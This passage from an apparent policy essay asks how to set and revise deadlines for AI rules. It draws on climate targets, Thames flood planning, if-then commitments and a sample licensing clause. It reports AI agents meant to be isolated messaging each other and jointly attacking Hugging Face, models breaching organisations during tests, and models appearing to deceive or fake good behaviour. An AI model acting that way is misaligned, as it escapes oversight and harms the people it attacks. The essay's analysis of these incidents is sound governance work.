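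Newman advises campaigners to "play a long game" by building organisations, cultivating politicians and winning small victories, as the climate movement did over decades. His advice depends on his view in 2023 that the really serious risks lay in the medium and long term. Some forecasters now expect them much sooner, and if they are right, a strategy that takes decades won't work. But nobody can create experienced organisations in the few months before a deadline, so the early part of his plan is useful on either timetable.

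The climate campaigner most directly addresses what happens when a threshold is passed. The 1.5°C goal gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge. When 2024 averaged more than 1.5°C, the movement had to explain quickly that it hadn't lost. The campaigner sees a similar fixation in AI debates about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and suggests looking for preparations that make sense under every scenario. This is a good way to handle uncertainty about the date, but a legislator following it still wouldn't know when the preparations have to be ready.

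A specialist in climate governance has argued in an essay that AI could compress decades of risk into a few training cycles by 2027. A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels were true but gave AI policymakers little to act on. The specialist agreed that the essay was mainly a diagnosis and offered three proposals: legally binding capability thresholds for releasing a model, treaties that disadvantage countries that leave, and campaigns through existing political channels. None of them includes a date. The first also needs an agreed measure of dangerous capability, which the specialist conceded has been difficult to set.

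Resources calls for efforts to reduce AI risk to begin immediately but sets no end date. Harvard International Review finds that most experts who make the comparison suggest an equivalent of the IPCC rather than a treaty. Such an institution could supply the estimates behind a deadline, but as the IPCC's history shows, others would choose the date.

### Rules that follow incidents

Perhaps none of these dates matters much, because governments pass strict rules only after something has gone wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the British policy institute Chatham House, supports this view. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China and the weakness of international institutions make binding global rules close to impossible in normal times. A crisis can change that briefly, because it concentrates authority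 and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks.

Not every crisis produces lasting rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect them when the problem is undeniable, the harm affects all major powers equally, the field has respected technical experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. They cite COVID-19 as a failure, because governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines, and say climate change has produced only inadequate commitments. The climate campaigner agrees, pointing out that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change on the scale of the problem. The campaigner explains this by citing the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a disruptive movement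 and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis.

An early test came in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

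Responses came quickly. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slower pace. Later that month the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents, similar to the back-channels Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended in March. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

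All this took less than three months, while the appeal for red lines by the end of 2026 had been public for more than a year without producing an agreement. The order of events doesn't prove that the attacks caused the accord or the channel to China, since AI capabilities were also rising quickly and governments had other reasons to talk. But the incidents seem to have influenced powerful people more than the date did.

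The incidents didn't produce binding rules, which is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions would predict. The direct harm fell on a few organisations rather than on all major powers. The framing was also contested, and according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, some commentators played down the Hugging Face attack as a test with the guardrails deliberately off.

The incident-driven account also leaves out rules that governments adopted without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises as case studies, so their method can't show how often governments act without a crisis. Britain passed its Climate Change Act without a national climate catastrophe, and the EU adopted its AI Act two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

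A forecast could also set the date by which a draft treaty has to be ready, even if only an incident persuades governments to sign it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, and cite an amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Waiting for an incident works if the first serious ones are recoverable, as those of 2026 were. If the first is an irreversible loss of control, there will be no time to sign a treaty, and only rules already in force could have prevented it.

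## Ways to write a date that can survive new evidence

A government that wants AI rules in force before a serious incident still has to choose a date, and the forecast behind it will probably change before the date arrives. Lawmakers can allow for this when they write the date. Climate law offers some techniques, but the most developed ones come from flood planning.

### Odds, assumptions and reviews

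The easiest improvement is to publish the odds and the assumptions next to the date. A single set of carbon budgets supports exhaustion dates eleven years apart, so "2029" means little without "at even odds". *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), a paper on planning for floods and droughts, recommends giving a rough range instead of an exact year. In its example, a measure stops being adequate after 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

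An assumption is most useful when readers can tell which way the date will move if it fails. The Environment Agency's long-term plan for managing flood risk in the Thames Estuary assumes that forecasts of high tides will be accurate to within 0.2 metres by 2040 (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). If they aren't, London may have to raise its river walls sooner. An AI law could likewise record that its date assumes a doubling time of 131 days, so that readers can tell how a doubling time of 89 days would move the date. Journalists and politicians can still leave out the odds, as they did with "twelve years". The odds for AI would also rest largely on forecasters' judgement.

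A published review rule settles in advance who may move the date, when, and on what evidence. Climate scientists re-estimate the carbon budget every year by a published method, but no law changes its deadline to match. Under the Thames plan, the agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and updates the whole plan every ten. The deadlines change as a result, but the heights the walls have to reach stay the same.

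The first full update, in 2023, brought the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency must also now decide by 2040, instead of 2050, on the future of the barrier, a row of movable gates in east London that keeps out storm tides. An AI law could copy this by fixing what developers have to do and letting only the starting date vary.

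However, reviews can run late. The Environment Agency had planned its next one for 2025 but didn't add a summary to its collection page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), until August 2026. In seven months, the sea in the estuary rises by about two millimetres, whereas AI time horizons would double once or twice, so an AI review would have to take place at least yearly. Governments can also use reviews to postpone the rules indefinitely, unless the rule limits how far a review can move the date.

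### Steps, inspectors and penalties

Near-term interim steps show early whether anyone is preparing. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* assigns each step to a named party. Councils have until 2030 to work out how riverside development can include higher defences, and owners of the walls downstream of the barrier have until 2040 to adapt or raise them. For AI, a government might appoint a testing body by March, publish draft tests by June and hold a trial inspection by September. Interim steps don't ensure success. Canada's 2026 milestone revealed a failure years before the main deadline, but no remedy followed. A government can also complete every step on time and still end up with tests that detect nothing useful.

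Someone independent has to report on progress toward the date, as the Climate Change Committee does in Britain. Without such reporting, hundreds of corporate targets for 2020 lapsed unnoticed. An AI inspector would need access to unreleased models, because those may reach a threshold first. Under its current policy, Anthropic (2026) appoints outside experts to review its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and in February it said its models did not yet require such a review. A company that controls an inspector's access can also limit what the inspector discloses, as when Anthropic redacted METR's most informative evidence about the company.

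Few climate targets carry a consequence fixed in advance, and Canada avoided Kyoto's by leaving the treaty. The Thames estuary has a better example. Organisations and landowners other than the Environment Agency look after 88% of its more than 3,000 walls and embankments. If an owner in London neglects one, an 1879 act lets the agency do the work and recover the cost. This gets the wall repaired, which a fine alone would not do. Outside the area the act covers, the agency can only ask for a contribution.

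The AI equivalent would be a default rule that takes effect if officials haven't finished the detailed ones. For instance, the default could bar companies from releasing any new model above a certain capability without individual approval. But a harsh default gives companies and ministers a strong reason to have it repealed before it applies.

### How a trigger works on the Thames

A trigger sets off an action when a measurement reaches a certain value, whatever the year. Haasnoot and her co-authors built a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways around this idea. Planners first define success, such as no floods and enough fresh water for 100 years. They list the possible measures and test each in many scenarios to estimate its "sell-by date", when it will no longer be good enough. Then they join the measures into pathways, which look like routes on a metro map, with a transfer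 to a new measure wherever an old one stops working.

The planners also choose "signposts", quantities to monitor, and set a trigger value for each. When a signpost reaches its trigger value, the next action begins. The government carries out only the first actions and whatever keeps the later options open. In a simplified Dutch case, Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that current water management in the Rhine delta will remain adequate for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten years.

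One signpost on the Thames is how often the barrier closes. The Environment Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream reduce closures because the agency can then let higher tides up the river. The barrier closed 50 times from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but this did not count as reaching the limit, because the limit is an average and only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures. The agency has found no statistically significant increase in closures. A trigger based on a single year would have started a large building programme decades early, the same mistake as treating the heat of 2024 as a breach of the Paris Agreement.

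But London can't wait for the average to reach 50, because raising the walls takes many years. The agency therefore projects when that will happen and works back to a deadline, such as 2050. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates future closures and gives a minimum, an average and a maximum. So a trigger for slow work still depends on a forecast. A trigger can replace a date only if the response takes less time than the danger takes to grow from the trigger value to the harmful one.

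The number of closures also depends on how operators use the barrier. They now close it for river floods in west London as well as for tides, so it closes more often than under the original procedures, according to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page*. The plan phases out closures for river floods by 2035. The count therefore reflects changes in policy as well as changes in the sea, just as a count of AI incidents might reflect better reporting as well as more dangerous models.

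Keeping options open costs money too. The Environment Agency needs the right to land for every possible replacement of the Thames Barrier until it chooses one, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. There is also little evidence yet that the method leads to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that short-term results cannot prove a planning method, and the largest decision in the Thames plan may be 14 years away.

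### If-then commitments and the leaders' call

AI companies have used triggers since 2023. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the basic form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

In his main example, the "tripwire" capability concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model has it if its advice would give a malicious person without relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them.

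Nobody can run that experiment for real, so testers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these probably can't do the harder thing, but if it passes, the testers still don't know whether it can. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become mandatory when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

This approach is attractive mainly because people don't have to agree on a forecast. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strict safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects little more than testing. A fixed date can't satisfy both. Transformer reports on a similar proposal for governments, a blueprint that sets out in advance the policy response to each possible condition, such as a capability or a demonstrated harm.

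Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he thought the approach would eventually need regulation. He imagined that policymakers might be able to base rules on tested commitments after about two years, in September 2026. By then, according to Anthropic, California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That duty is weaker than a shared tripwire with a fixed response.

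That September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement calling for international triggers. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

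Under this proposal, crossing the threshold guarantees only a meeting. Governments can agree to that more easily than to a pause, and they wouldn't have to argue about whether to meet. But the meeting would help only if states arrived with a draft they could sign.

### What happens when a trigger comes close

Anthropic's experience casts doubt on the idea that triggers are harder to evade than dates because nobody can argue with a measurement. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause.

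Anthropic rewrote the policy's trigger as the company got close to it, saying it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Its reasons were that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, Washington had little interest in regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

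An earlier trigger in the same policy did work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it has applied them as a precaution when unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. It could implement these safeguards on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost, but it might need governments' help to meet the higher levels. Legal climate targets also tended to survive when they were easy to meet.

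*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. Karnofsky had suggested such escape clauses in 2024. This answers the charge of a broken promise, but also means the trigger bound the company no more firmly than a law binds the parliament that can repeal it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

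Measurements can fail near the threshold, where they matter most. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. METR had a similar problem when its tasks became too short to measure the best models reliably.

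*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher criticism. It argues that companies should pause now because models have already done, or nearly done, things a careful person might have chosen as triggers in 2020, such as appearing to deceive people or faking good behaviour. This is partly hindsight, because anyone choosing triggers today knows which ones models have already met. But the post identifies a real danger, that people get used to each new capability and move the threshold a little further away.

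Lawmakers can have rules take effect on a date or at a trigger, whichever comes first. The date arrives whether or not anyone can measure anything, and the trigger can respond to a capability that arrives early. This combination can bring the rules forward but not delay them, so the law also needs a review rule in case the danger turns out to be far off.

### "Rules by the end of 2027", rewritten

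Suppose a legislator wants companies to need a licence for the most capable AI models by the end of 2027, because models may soon do research projects that take a skilled person a month. The earlier calculation from OpenAI's success rates provides the forecast, with a doubling time of 131 days for the central date and METR's other two trends for the range. A rewritten clause might look like this:

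| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Date | Licensing begins on 31 December 2027. This is one year before the central forecast of December 2028 (range: April 2028 to January 2030). |
| Trigger | Licensing begins sooner if an independent body, which tests the leading models every month, finds that any model, released or not, completes half of a set of week-long research tasks. It then begins 60 days after the finding. |
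| Review | The body repeats the forecast every June by a published method. If the forecast moves earlier, the date moves with it, with 60 days' notice. If it moves later, parliament may vote to postpone the date to one year before the new forecast, but by no more than a year at each review. |
| Consequence | If the detailed licence conditions are not ready when licensing begins, no company may release a more capable model without the body's individual approval. |

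The trigger is a week of work (40 hours) and the danger level is a month (167 hours), about two doublings later. At 131 days per doubling, the buffer is about nine months.

Suppose the forecast moves a year earlier, to December 2027. Under the original wording, the rules would take effect the same month the capability arrives. How much the new clause helps depends on why the forecast moved. If a company has an unreleased model with a horizon about seven times longer than expected, but the pace of progress is unchanged, models reach the week-long tasks in March 2027. The body learns this within a month, and licensing begins by late June, about six months before the dangerous capability arrives. The detailed conditions may not be ready by then, in which case companies need individual approval.

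If progress has sped up instead, horizons double about every 70 days. Models then reach the week-long tasks in late July, and the buffer shrinks from nine months to less than five. The trigger alone would start licensing between late September and late October. The June review would start it sooner, at the end of August, because the recalculated date, December 2026, has already passed and licensing begins after the 60 days' notice. With tests every three months and no review, licensing might not begin until late December.

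Suppose instead that the June 2027 review moves the forecast two years later, to December 2030. The original wording would impose licences three years before the danger, and a government under pressure from companies might repeal it. Under the new clause, parliament can postpone the date to the end of 2028 and, if the forecast still holds a year later, to the end of 2029. If the old forecast was right after all, models will reach the week-long tasks in March 2028, and the trigger will start licensing by late June, six months before models can do a month of work.

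| Forecast | Month-long tasks | Original wording | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | December 2028 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| A year earlier, stronger hidden model | December 2027 | December 2027 | By late June 2027 |
| A year earlier, faster progress | December 2027 | December 2027 | End of August 2027 |
| Two years later | December 2030 | December 2027 | December 2029, after two votes |

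The clause has no effect until parliament passes it, which for the hidden model would have to happen by the spring of 2027. It also assumes the body can measure performance on week-long tasks. To guard against failed tests, a legislator might add that licensing begins as soon as the body can no longer rule out that a model has reached the trigger. But Karnofsky thinks nobody will probably ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, so on a strict reading licensing would begin on the first day. The legislator would have to specify how much doubt is enough to start licensing, and companies would then contest that number instead of the date.
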